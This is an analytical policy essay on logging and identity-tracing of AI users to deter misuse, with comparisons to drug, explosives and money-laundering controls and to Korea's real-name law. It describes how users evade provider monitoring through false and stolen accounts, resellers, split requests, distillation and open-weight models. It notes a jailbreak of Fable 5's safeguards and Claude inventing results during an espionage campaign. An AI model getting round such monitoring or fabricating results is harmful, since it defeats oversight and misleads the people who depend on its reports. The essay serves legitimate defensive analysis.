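Western Australia made it compulsory for pharmacies to record pseudoephedrine sales in 2010. The number of requests that pharmacists denied had been rising by about 14% a year before then, and afterwards fell by about 20% a year, according to *Evaluation of pseudoephedrine pharmacy sales before and after mandatory recording requirements* (Hattingh, Varsani and colleagues, 2016). Suspicious buyers may have given up, or they may have learned to avoid suspicion. An AI provider that sees fewer flagged requests after it announces logging will face the same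 uncertainty.

*Pharmaceutical sales of pseudoephedrine* (Mazerolle, McGuffog and colleagues, 2017), a longer study of Queensland, compared police records from before and after the database. It found a fall in production offences that could easily have been chance, no effect on possession offences, and a significant rise in supply offences. *Commentary on Mazerolle et al. (2017)* suggests that imported methamphetamine may make such a database unnecessary.

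### Chemicals for making explosives

The European Union restricts some explosives precursors and monitors sales of others. Under Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, members of the public cannot buy chemicals such as nitric acid above a set concentration unless their country licenses buyers. Anyone can still buy acetone, which is used in nail-varnish remover, and sellers do not have to record every buyer. But shops and online marketplaces must report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. Warning signs include a customer who cannot explain what the product is for, wants an unusual quantity or refuses to show ID.

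In 2017, the European Commission reviewed an earlier version of these rules and concluded that less of the restricted chemicals was on the market and that police were receiving more reports. This is weak evidence about the rules' effect on attacks, which are too rare for the kind of comparisons researchers made with drug labs. The terrorists who attacked Paris in 2015 and Brussels in 2016 made explosives from such chemicals while the earlier rules were in force.

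A report of a suspicious purchase can lead police to a bomb, but it does not always prevent an attack. In 2015 staff at a hardware store in Frankfurt reported a couple who had bought hydrogen peroxide under a false name, and police found a pipe bomb at their home. In Norway, Anders Behring Breivik had set up a farm business, which gave him an apparently good reason to buy the fertiliser for his 2011 Oslo bomb. Customs had passed his name to the security service because of a small order from a Polish chemicals dealer. An official inquiry criticised the service for responding slowly, but could not say that a faster response would have prevented the attack.

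### Money laundering

Banks have checked customers and reported suspicious activity for decades, and *Know Your Scientist* borrows their model. US banks must also report cash transactions above $10,000, so launderers split large sums into smaller deposits, a practice called "smurfing".

US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in 2017 that European authorities investigated only about 10% of such reports further. The economist Előd Takáts has explained that when regulators fine banks for failing to file reports but not for filing useless ones, banks report almost everything, and investigators can no longer pick out the serious cases.

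Authorities seize very little criminal money. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion a year and that authorities seized less than 1% of it, probably around 0.2%. Ronald Pol, a researcher on financial crime, estimated in 2020 that the anti-money-laundering system took less than 0.1% of criminal funds, and that complying with it cost more than a hundred times what authorities recovered. These figures are rough because nobody knows how much criminal money there is, and they leave out crimes that people didn't commit because they couldn't hide the proceeds. Even so, weak tracing already did worse than a plain answer in the earlier model, and a provider's monitoring would do worse still if it stopped only 1% of malicious users.

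### What decided the outcome

| System | What a determined buyer needed | Who judged the purchase | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPLEx with the federal limit | A few more friends or false IDs | Software that added up grams | Labs increased |
| NPLEx with strict annual limits | Over four times as many buyers | The same software | Labs fell by about half in a year |
| Arkansas after 2011 | A local ID and a believable illness | A pharmacist, before each sale | Labs fell by 95% in four years |
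| Project STOP | Several IDs, or careful timing | Pharmacists, and a police flag with one threshold | Fewer suspicious buyers, no matching fall in labs |
| Bank reporting | Many small deposits or a front company | Investigators with far too many reports | Under 1% of funds seized |

Logging worked worst when people could assemble a dangerous quantity from purchases that were each lawful. It has the same weakness against an AI user who splits a plan into mundane questions, and a limit on each account will not stop him if he can easily get more accounts. Kentucky's experience suggests a provider can make splitting harder by lowering the limit for each identity, as long as honest users rarely need more.

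The Arkansas pharmacists and the Frankfurt shop staff assessed customers in person before or soon after the sale, while most of the banks' reports sat in a queue. A provider should therefore ask for no more reports than its reviewers can read promptly.

### Where an answer differs from a chemical

A methamphetamine producer uses up his tablets and has to buy more, which gives the pharmacist and the police another chance to notice him. An intruder can keep an AI's answer and send it to others. Annual purchase limits have no real equivalent for AI answers, because one verified user can supply everyone, though limits could still help when a project needs a long series of new answers. Copying also matters less when an answer goes out of date. A list of flaws in one company's software loses its value once the company fixes them, but a method for altering a virus stays useful.

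An AI provider has a large advantage over a pharmacist because the content of a request can hint at what the user plans to do. If 70 people each buy a box of tablets for the same meth cook, the pharmacy log shows 70 ordinary purchases. With AI requests, software may be able to spot a plan that someone has split across several accounts.

Moving the supply elsewhere also has different consequences for methamphetamine and AI. Home labs burn people, poison houses and endanger children, so closing them did good even though users could buy imported methamphetamine instead. Oregon's child welfare department had not taken a child from a home with an active lab since 2007. When an intruder who has been refused gets his list of flaws from an open-weight model instead, the company he breaks into is no better off.

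## How easily can a user escape the trace, and what happens to those who are found?

An intruder who wants an AI system's help without leaving his name can use other people's identities, as smurfing groups did to buy cold tablets. He can also go through a middleman or use a model that no provider monitors. Each route breaks the trace at a different point and has a different drawback for him.

| Route | Where the trace ends | What it costs the user |
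|---|---|---|
| False or borrowed identity | A name that belongs to nobody, or to someone else | A new identity after every ban |
| Stolen account | The person or company he stole it from | He loses access once the owner or the provider notices |
| Reseller | The reseller | The reseller can read, keep and sell what he writes |
| Many accounts at once | A fragment of the plan in each log | Many identities, and the work of coordinating them |
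| Open-weight model | Nowhere | A weaker model, and computers to run it on |

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides much of the evidence on these routes. It covers operations the company broke up between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic calls these its most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse, so they are better evidence about skilled users than about other users.

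Stolen access can last for weeks. Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands money for not leaking it, stole a company's AI keys, the codes that let software use a paying customer's account. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anyone tracing the attacks through the log during that time would have found the company whose key was stolen. Anthropic's security programme requires organisations to replace their keys every seven days. That rule would have cut the three weeks to one, provided the thieves could not steal the new key as well.

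Resellers offer a cheap way to hide, but Anthropic found that they often save their customers' exchanges without permission, and that some sell them to companies that train AI models. Even a user who avoids American models may have his requests logged by an American company. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, passed some of its customers' requests to Claude without telling them. One customer, whom Anthropic believes to be linked to the Chinese army, uploaded camera footage of a person under surveillance to what he thought was Kimi.

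### Thousands of false accounts

The largest numbers of false accounts come from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In their September advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of making millions of requests to American models for this purpose since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to the agencies, the companies bought access through resellers that "undermine traceability", shared subscriptions among teams of developers, and spread the work over several providers so that no single provider would see all of it.

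CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that AI companies also distil models as part of legitimate work. When the White House made a similar accusation in April, the Chinese embassy called it slander, PC Gamer reported.

In February, Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges, according to Just Security. The table shows the average activity per account, calculated from figures in Anthropic's September report.

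| Company | Period | Accounts | Exchanges with Claude | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Busiest day | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | About 860 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 10 days | 273 | 770,609 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 10 days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 6 |

Accounts in Moonshot's network averaged six requests a day, no more than an ordinary customer's account. Some probably made far more, but a provider that examined each account separately could easily have missed the network. Anthropic therefore looks for signs that accounts belong together and tries to trace the whole group to one organisation. But when Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

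Few criminals have Alibaba's budget, but they can use the same resellers. DeepSeek and Xiaomi also sent requests through some of the accounts Alibaba used. A Chinese app studio used similar resellers to run fake dating apps, where more than 4,700 fake personas chatted with at least 25,000 people in two weeks.

A provider can make the trace harder to escape by checking identities only when an account looks suspicious. Anthropic can demand proof of identity from accounts that show signs of resale or of use from a country it does not serve, and it bans those that fail. Most honest users never face a check. A reseller with thousands of accounts needs a person or a convincing forgery for each one Anthropic challenges.

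### Biologists behind concealed accounts

The same report describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could support biological weapons.

| Subject | How the user hid | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | A platform for dozens of researchers, which used resellers and invented accounts | A classifier blocked the requests, which led to an investigation |
| Avian influenza | A connection that seemed to come from the US, and an anonymous email address | Only Anthropic's weakest models helped, over several weeks and thousands of messages |
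| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | A reseller with more than a dozen customers | Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
| Venoms | Evasion of Anthropic's regional block | The work went largely unimpeded |
| Toxins and a viral protein | Evasion of the regional block, and deliberately vague descriptions | The work went largely unimpeded |

The chikungunya case began in May 2026 with a grant application. The virus causes fever and severe pain, and the applicants wanted to find mutations that would help it spread and escape the immune system. The application presented them as civilians, but a military institute was to do the work. Anthropic's classifier had already blocked every related exchange, but the company investigated further because of the military connection. It found a platform that gave life scientists in countries Anthropic does not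 serve hidden access to Claude.

Anthropic banned the accounts that month, helped partners take down the resellers' networks, and informed other AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days, and within weeks he was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities.

It is hard to tell how long the researchers had gone unnoticed, because Anthropic says when it found or banned most of the accounts but not when the work began. The messages about avian influenza spanned several weeks, which suggests that detection was slow in that case, although the models involved could do little more than clerical work.

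Anthropic links some of the research to state institutions or state funding, but withholds the names of the institutions, the countries and some of the biological agents. It says the people were working scientists whom naming could put in danger, and it does not claim they meant any harm. But in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models.

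Anthropic's more cautious reading fits the published evidence better. A state laboratory that studies how a virus escapes immunity may be working on a vaccine, and many scientists use a hidden route because their country has no open one. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

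The cases are better evidence about tracing than about weapons. A refusal set off the chikungunya investigation, but the classifier did not block the smallpox-related application. It also mostly let the venom and toxin work through, by design, because it targets known weapons. In the smallpox-related case, Anthropic could link the account to a group it had banned earlier. Anthropic concludes that to offer such capabilities safely, it needs information about accounts and institutions and must retain some data. That conclusion suits a company that already wants to keep more data, but it follows fairly directly from cases in which harmless and dangerous research looked alike.

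### Models that nobody monitors

Everyone in these cases still depended on a provider's servers. Someone who runs an open-weight model on his own computers leaves no record with any AI provider, and no provider can refuse him access or ban him. How much capability he gives up depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best hosted models.

Overall, open-weight models are about three months behind publicly available closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the score of today's best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November and 93 days on 3 December, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

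The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Writing for the research group Epoch AI in October, Barry put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a gap of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. None of these figures is specific to biology.

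A few months' lead can be enough to fix software flaws before attackers find them, but it does not keep a capability restricted for long. In June Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected organisations. About five months later, in November, Kimi K3.1 Pro became available for anyone to download. By December it had performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three simulated networks that AISI uses to test hacking skills, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

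These models are also cheap enough for ordinary criminals. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, had Z.ai's GLM-5.3 study security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. It produced working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each, a minor expense for the intruder in the earlier example, who expects to make $50,000. The model's safeguards might not stop him either. The Decoder reported that an earlier Kimi model helped with exploits and attacks without objecting when AISI and its American counterpart tested it.

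This outside option weakens both refusal and tracing. Suppose that a malicious user can get 80% of the uplift from a downloaded model, and that every malicious user the provider refuses, deters or stops switches to it. With the earlier model's starting numbers, a plain answer leads to an expected harm of 10 per request. A perfect refusal now prevents 2 of that harm instead of all 10, and a traced answer prevents 1.4 instead of 7, so each loses four fifths of its effect. Honest users who are refused can switch too, so a refusal also harms them less than before if they have the skill and equipment to run the other model.

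Tracing may drive away more malicious users than refusal does, because it gives them a reason to leave before they ask anything. Someone who expects only a refusal can safely try the best model first and take whatever it declines elsewhere. The developer of the chikungunya platform, for example, routed sensitive biology requests to more permissive models and tested that they no longer reached Claude. But the researchers kept using Claude to edit their writing, which is how Anthropic learned that the project had continued after the bans. A user who fears being identified has to keep even the harmless parts of his plan from the provider, since it could identify him from those too.

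A malicious user who leaves has to use a model that is some months behind, so his leaving still has some safety benefit. But the provider can no longer see what he is doing or warn his victims. Malicious users who stay despite an identity check get the best answers available, and they will include the people most confident that their false names won't be discovered.

False accounts may also be narrowing the gap. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic adds that training a model on another model's answers, known as distillation, can give it dangerous capabilities even if the answers hardly mention dangerous subjects, and does not give it the original's safeguards. A provider that fails to detect distillation therefore helps create a model that its malicious users can use to avoid being traced.

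### What a ban achieves

Most people whom a provider catches lose their accounts. What else happens depends on who they are and where they live.

In the best-known case, an espionage campaign from September 2025, hackers used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code to attack about 30 companies and government bodies. The Verge's *Hackers use Anthropic’s AI model Claude once again* reports Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote exploit code and collected passwords, though it sometimes made results up. Anthropic said at the time that the hackers got into a small number of their targets, and that it spent about ten days working out the extent of the operation.

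Anthropic blamed a group backed by the Chinese state, though The Express Tribune described that attribution as still under scrutiny. Anthropic suspended the accounts and alerted potential victims, but did not announce any arrests.

The warnings may have mattered more than the suspensions. A company that learns of a break-in can change its passwords and fix the weakness the hackers used, even if nobody identifies them. So a log can reduce harm even when nobody is punished, if the provider reads it soon enough. The suspensions did little to discourage others. By September 2026 Anthropic had seen the same method, with AI agents doing most of the work, in every type of attacker it investigated.

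Some bans come too late. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and split the work across many sessions to hide its purpose. By the time Anthropic banned the group, it had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and built its own simulation software, which runs without Claude.

A ban can also cut off work unrelated to the offence. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a small Russian team developing a swarm of attack drones, and the team had used eight of the accounts only for ordinary freelance jobs. Banning all nine makes sense if the same people control them, but if the link is weaker, some people who lose access may be innocent.

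### How often does a trace lead to a person?

No published figure shows how often a trace leads to a person being penalized. Providers report selected cases and the number of accounts they ban, and courts do not count the convictions that began with an AI provider's log.

Anthropic's September report is at best weak evidence of how often users who are found get arrested. It describes five biology cases and six in which people worked on conventional weapons or sought information and parts for them. It reports bans in these 11 cases, and in several of them information passed to partners or authorities, but no arrests. Even if the cases were a random sample, zero arrests in 11 would be compatible with a true arrest rate of up to about 24%, at the usual 95% confidence level. But Anthropic chose them because they were unusual, and most of the people involved were out of reach of American police.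 Arrests can also follow months later or stay secret.

The four-step chain described earlier leads to the right person 41% of the time if each step works 80% of the time. If that person then has a one in ten chance of facing a court that will convict him, the overall chance of conviction is about 4%. For a state employee who stays in his own country, it is close to zero, whatever the provider records.

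Offenders do make mistakes. The report describes a French-speaking member of the ShinyHunters group who exposed the address of one of his servers and several access codes. He also ran a shop for stolen payment cards under a web address that imitated the French national police. Anthropic lists three of his aliases, but connecting an alias with a legal name usually takes records from other companies, which the police can demand and Anthropic cannot.

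### When chats become evidence

The police have had more success with people who used AI under their own names. In October 2025 US prosecutors charged a man with starting the fire that grew into the deadly Palisades fire in Los Angeles. Their complaint cited an image of a burning forest that he had asked ChatGPT to make months earlier. It also said he had asked ChatGPT whether someone is at fault if a cigarette starts a fire. He pleaded not guilty. After a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, the police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. He could not be prosecuted because he had killed himself.

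In both cases the investigators started with a crime and a suspect, and used the chats to learn what he had known or intended. This is much easier than starting with a break-in and searching millions of accounts for the person who got help with it. The cases also provide little evidence about deterrence, because neither man seems to have tried to hide.

Sometimes a provider flags a user before any harm occurs but does not tell the police. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a user in British Columbia after its systems flagged conversations about violence. Employees considered telling the police, but the company decided that there was no credible, imminent threat, which its rules required for a report. In February 2026 the same person, by then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, most of them at a school. After the attack, OpenAI contacted the police and discovered that the user had opened a second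 account after the ban. It later said that it would have reported the first account under its revised rules.

Nothing was wrong with the record in this case. OpenAI had the conversations and the account eight months before the attack, but it only banned the user, who got around the ban. Nobody can know whether a report to the police would have prevented the killings, but they could at least have investigated.

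A lower threshold for reporting would produce many more false alarms. Suppose a provider flags 10,000 users a year for violent conversations and five of them will go on to attack someone. If it reported them all, the police would receive 1,999 harmless cases for every dangerous one, and could end up with too many reports to read, like the investigators who receive bank reports. A provider can reduce the false alarms by having people review the flags and reporting only users who name a target, a date or a weapon, but some attackers will never be that specific.

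### Borders and divided knowledge

Many of the people in Anthropic's report had broken the company's rules without clearly breaking the law where they lived. A scientist with a government grant to study a virus may be doing what his government wants. Anthropic banned several of the biology accounts for using Claude from a country it does not serve, which violates its terms of service but which local authorities are unlikely to prosecute.

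The same holds for companies. After the White House announced a plan against distillation in April, Lawfare doubted that it would deter China's AI laboratories. Moonshot and Alibaba are large, well-known businesses that the US government has publicly named, so identification alone should deter them if it deters anyone. Yet Anthropic attributes more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot and 151 million to Alibaba between May and July, after the April accusation. The threat of exposure would deter a spy even less if the provider never learns the spy's name.

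American companies could do more about users at home and about those who move from one provider to another. If a provider bans a user without telling the others, he can switch to one of them the same day. He can also take a request that one model refuses straight to a competitor's. Anthropic says it shared its findings about the chikungunya platform and the dating apps with other AI companies. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and resellers of access regularly compare what they see, because an operation that looks harmless to each of them may be obvious once they combine their information.

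Companies can compare only the records they have kept. The chikungunya platform used a service with zero data retention to hide the content of its requests. After the bans, its customers continued to reach Claude through partners that also had zero data retention.

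## What does tracing do to privacy, and can the damage be limited?

The chikungunya platform hid its requests behind zero data retention, but banks, hospitals and law firms want the same arrangement because they hold other people's secrets. A log that might identify one intruder also contains the lawful questions other people asked that month. Those people may stop asking. A court or government may demand the log, and thieves may steal the identity data linked to it. People without the right identity documents may never get access.

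### Do people avoid lawful questions when someone is watching?

In June 2013 documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency was monitoring internet use on a very large scale. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, measured whether people then read less about sensitive subjects on Wikipedia. He chose 48 articles on subjects that the Department of Homeland Security associates with terrorism, such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, and counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. He then fitted one trend line to the months before the leak and another to the months after it:

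Views = b₀ + b₁t + b₂D + b₃(t − t₀)D

Here t is the month, t₀ is June 2013, and D is 0 before the leak and 1 after it. The coefficient b₂ is the immediate change in views, and b₃ is the change in their trend. Penney left out the Hamas article, whose views jumped during two wars in Gaza. Views of the other 47 articles were rising by about 41,000 a month before the leak. They dropped by nearly 700,000 immediately after it, then fell by about 26,000 a month.

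| Articles | Immediate change in views |
|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism | −25% |
| The 30 of these that raised the most privacy concerns | −26% |
| 23 on security agencies and related subjects | −19%, or −7% after a statistical correction |
| 34 on infrastructure | −2% |
| All of English Wikipedia | −15% |

Since Wikipedia as a whole lost 15% of its views that month, surveillance can explain only about 11 points of the 26% drop. The comparison with articles on security agencies is also weaker than Penney suggests. He calls their 19% fall statistically insignificant, but in his appendix it is significant at the 5% level (p = 0.010). The fall largely disappears once he corrects for the similarity between one month's traffic and the next.

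The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) points out that Penney's study counted only views from desktop computers, while readers were moving to phones. That gradual move would not cause a sudden drop in June, but it could account for part of the later decline. Penney could not tell whether readers found the same material elsewhere, and his data end too soon to show whether they came back.

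*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) examined Google searches in 11 countries for 282 terms that people had rated for sensitivity. Penney reports that it found a 5% fall in searches for the sensitive terms. Together, the two studies suggest that some people avoid lawful subjects when they learn that a government is watching, though probably far fewer than Wikipedia's raw figures imply.

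Nobody appears to have measured this among AI users. They might react less, because a company's retention policy gets much less publicity than Snowden's disclosures did, or more, because a long conversation reveals more than a page view and an identity check links it to a name. In the earlier model, the value of a traced answer would fall from about 4.2 to 3.4 if a further 11% of honest users stayed away, and to 2.3 if 26% did. Tracing would still beat a perfect refusal in both cases.

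However, the model covers only dual-use requests, while Anthropic's 30-day retention initially applied to all traffic on its strongest models. Someone with an embarrassing medical question may hesitate to ask it too, and refusal rates would not include questions people never sent.

### Who else can get the records?

A court can force a provider to keep logs it has promised to delete. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company over copyright and wanted evidence of how ChatGPT used their articles. The obligation to keep new conversations ended that September, but the court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who were not accused of anything. Business customers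 with zero data retention were unaffected because OpenAI had not stored their conversations.

Anthropic makes a similar exception to its own 30-day limit. It deletes data automatically unless its safety systems have flagged the data or the law requires the company to keep it. By default, no employee can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and the system records each access in a log they cannot alter. These rules protect users against curious employees, but Anthropic would still have to hand over retained conversations if a valid court order required it.

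The longer a provider keeps requests, the more a thief can steal. If it deletes them after 30 days instead of a year, a single theft can expose only about a twelfth as many. Identity documents are more dangerous to lose than passwords, because users can't change their face or date of birth. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers who had attacked a contractor might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs, which the contractor had been using to review appeals about users' ages.

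A company that checks identities may use the data in ways its users don't expect. Gizmodo reports that researchers found that Persona, which checks identities for OpenAI and Anthropic, was comparing users' biometric data with government watchlists. Discord then dropped a plan to verify ages through Persona. A provider worried about terrorists might want such a comparison, but a user who thinks she is only proving her age has not agreed to it.

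### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea tried identity binding on most of its major websites. After several cases of online harassment around 2005, it passed a law requiring large sites to verify users' identities before letting them post, which took effect in July 2007. Users could still write under a nickname, but the site had to be able to find out who they were. Most sites used credit agencies, which checked a user's name against details such as the resident registration number that the state gives each citizen. The rule covered 35 sites in 2007 and 153 in 2009, after the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 visitors a day.

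Cho and Kim, in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, compared two political forums before and after the law. One used nicknames, and the other, run by a newspaper, already displayed real names. They counted posts containing any of 34 swear words. They also counted such posts on the nickname forum a year earlier, to see how it changed without a new law.

| Forum | Posts with swear words, first 60 days | Next 60 days |
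|---|---|---|
| Nicknames, before and after the law in 2007 | 5.2% | 3.7% |
| Nicknames, same season in 2006 | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| Real names, before and after the law in 2007 | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The law reduced the share of posts with swear words by about 2.2 percentage points, measured against the previous year. The share with slanderous expressions, such as vulgar nicknames for politicians, fell from 31% to 23%, whereas it had risen in 2006. This supports the idea that people behave better when someone can identify them, though the evidence comes from one nickname forum and a fixed list of words.

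It is less clear whose behaviour changed. Cho and Kim's summary credits frequent posters with the improvement. But when they followed individuals who had sworn in posts before the law took effect, occasional posters swore less afterwards and frequent posters swore more. Both results could be right if the frequent posters after the law were not the same people as before. The forum would then have become more polite even though its worst regular users had not reformed.

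The law does not seem to have silenced many people on these forums. In the first three weeks, posts on the nickname forum fell from 462 a day to 388, but about as many people took part as before, and posting later increased. Political events strongly influenced these numbers and could be hiding a modest loss.

Malicious comments fell only from 13.9% of forum messages in 2007 to 13.0% a year later, according to the regulator's own figures, cited in Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012). When the rule began to apply to YouTube in 2009, Google refused to verify users and disabled uploads instead.

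In July 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million people from SK Communications, which ran the websites Nate and Cyworld. The data included names, phone numbers, passwords and resident registration numbers, some of them encrypted. Inside Privacy blames South Korea's real-name law for making the breach worse. That is plausible, but Cho and Kim note that most large Korean sites already verified identities at sign-up before the law, so the hackers would probably have found much of the same data without it. The law did, however, prevent sites from choosing to stop identifying the people who posted.

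The Constitutional Court struck the rule down unanimously in August 2012. In the Constitutional Court of Korea's *2010 Heon Ma 47, 252 (consolidated)*, the judges accepted that reducing abuse was a legitimate aim and that identity checks were a reasonable way to pursue it. They objected to how much the rule took from everyone else:

- Less intrusive methods were available. Police could often trace an offender through an IP address, and sites could remove illegal posts. Someone using another person's name and number would defeat the identity check anyway.
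- The rule applied all year, on most major sites, whatever a person wanted to write. The court said it treated citizens as potential wrongdoers for the convenience of investigators.
- Sites had to keep the identity data until six months after a post came down, which could mean forever. This increased the risk of leaks, and of police using the data for other purposes.
- Foreigners and overseas Koreans without a registration number could not post at all.
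- The benefits were doubtful. Users could move to foreign sites, and the regulator's research did not show a significant fall in defamatory posts.

Not everyone agreed with the court. *Freedom of expression and the verification of identity policy in Korea* (2012) judges the policy a partial success that had kept public support. In 2022 the court itself voted five to four to uphold a narrower policy of identity checks on message boards run by public institutions (Choi, *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*).

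The court's point about less intrusive methods applies only partly to AI. The victim of an abusive comment can report it because it is public, and the site can then remove it, but an AI's answer to an intruder is private, and without a log nobody may ever find it. The objection to checking everyone all year applies more directly. A provider that asked for a passport before answering any question would repeat South Korea's mistake, while one that asked only before writing a working exploit would largely avoid it.

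### The order to shut out foreign nationals

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their launch. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. A US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but the company considered the bypass minor. It suspended both models for everyone, including Americans.

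Anthropic probably suspended access for everyone mainly because verifying nationality was difficult, although it did not say so at the time. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says only that it had to disable the models for all customers "to ensure compliance". In *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*, Mitchell (2026) reports that the company first restricted foreign nationals, then suspended everyone because it could not verify nationality in real time. Tom's Hardware gives the same reason, and The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) adds that the order took effect immediately.

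This explanation fits the circumstances. The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and applied to a model with hundreds of millions of users. A payment card does not show citizenship, and an IP address cannot distinguish an American in Boston from a French colleague at the next desk. Business accounts and automated systems made citizenship even harder to check. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide, warned customers that a foreign employee might reach the models indirectly through a company's internal tools.

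More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban. A former US cyber official told Bloomberg Government that such a restriction could split security teams and push people towards less transparent workarounds (*Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). The Commerce Department withdrew the controls after 18 days.

If Anthropic had held a copy of every user's passport, it could have obeyed the order within hours by cutting off foreigners and keeping its American customers. The executives would then have had less reason to protest on the foreigners' behalf. Identity records let a provider comply with a government more precisely, which helps the people the government favours and makes it easier to exclude the rest. Even without such an order, people can lose access because they lack the right credentials, as independent researchers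 do in some of the access programmes.

### Keeping the log where the provider cannot read it

Like Anthropic, OpenAI says it has to look at more than one conversation to detect some misuse. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an OpenAI executive's example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software and later asks what security tools can detect.

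Many of Anthropic's customers, especially those in regulated industries, understood the reason for 30-day retention but still objected. A bank that lets another company store its data may have to notify its own clients, change contracts and audit the new storage. Some laws also restrict who may read legal advice or reports on drug safety. In September, after consulting more than 100 customers, Anthropic announced an alternative in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

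Under this scheme, the log can stay in the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of it for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen credentials. If they find something, they alert the customer, whose staff investigate. Nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversations. The scheme is free, though customers pay for the storage.

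The scheme removes much of the privacy problem for a bank that wants to catch a thief using its account. It works less well when the customer itself misuses the model, because the alert goes to the suspect. The developer of the chikungunya platform would have learned which of his requests looked suspicious and could have reworded them. Anthropic therefore has to choose its eligible customers carefully. It may also find it harder to piece together a plan spread across several companies, because each company holds its own part of the evidence.

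Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers' security teams now have to deal with the alerts. The largest US banks have people for this, but a small hospital may not, and alerts don't protect anyone if nobody reads them. The log also still exists, and a court can order the customer to produce it instead of Anthropic.

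Anthropic accepted a temporary loss of monitoring to win these customers over. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers get zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, even though the company says it cannot detect the most sophisticated misuse under that arrangement. The new system is also meant for enterprises. After early reports of it in August, The Stack expected the 30-day policy to remain for Anthropic's strongest models.

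OpenAI released its counterpart, Private Safety Processing, in August. OpenAI says the system can detect risks that develop over several conversations without giving the company access to sensitive customer data. This requires keeping some information between conversations, so "zero retention" here means that OpenAI cannot read the data, not that all of it is deleted immediately. For GPT-6 Cyber, where the risk is greatest, OpenAI says organisations must set up the system before they can use the model with zero data retention. As with Anthropic's scheme, the less the provider can see, the more it has to rely on its automated system, because its staff cannot check a doubtful alert against the conversation.

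### Proving a fact without giving a name

Often a provider needs to know only one thing about a user, such as whether she works in a licensed laboratory. Cryptographers have known since the 1980s how to prove such a fact without revealing anything else. For a virologist, it could work like this:

1. Her university checks who she is and signs a digital statement that she works in a licensed laboratory. The statement is tied to a secret number, k, that never leaves her phone.
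2. When the provider asks for proof, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation showing that she holds a validly signed statement. It does not reveal her name, the signature or k.
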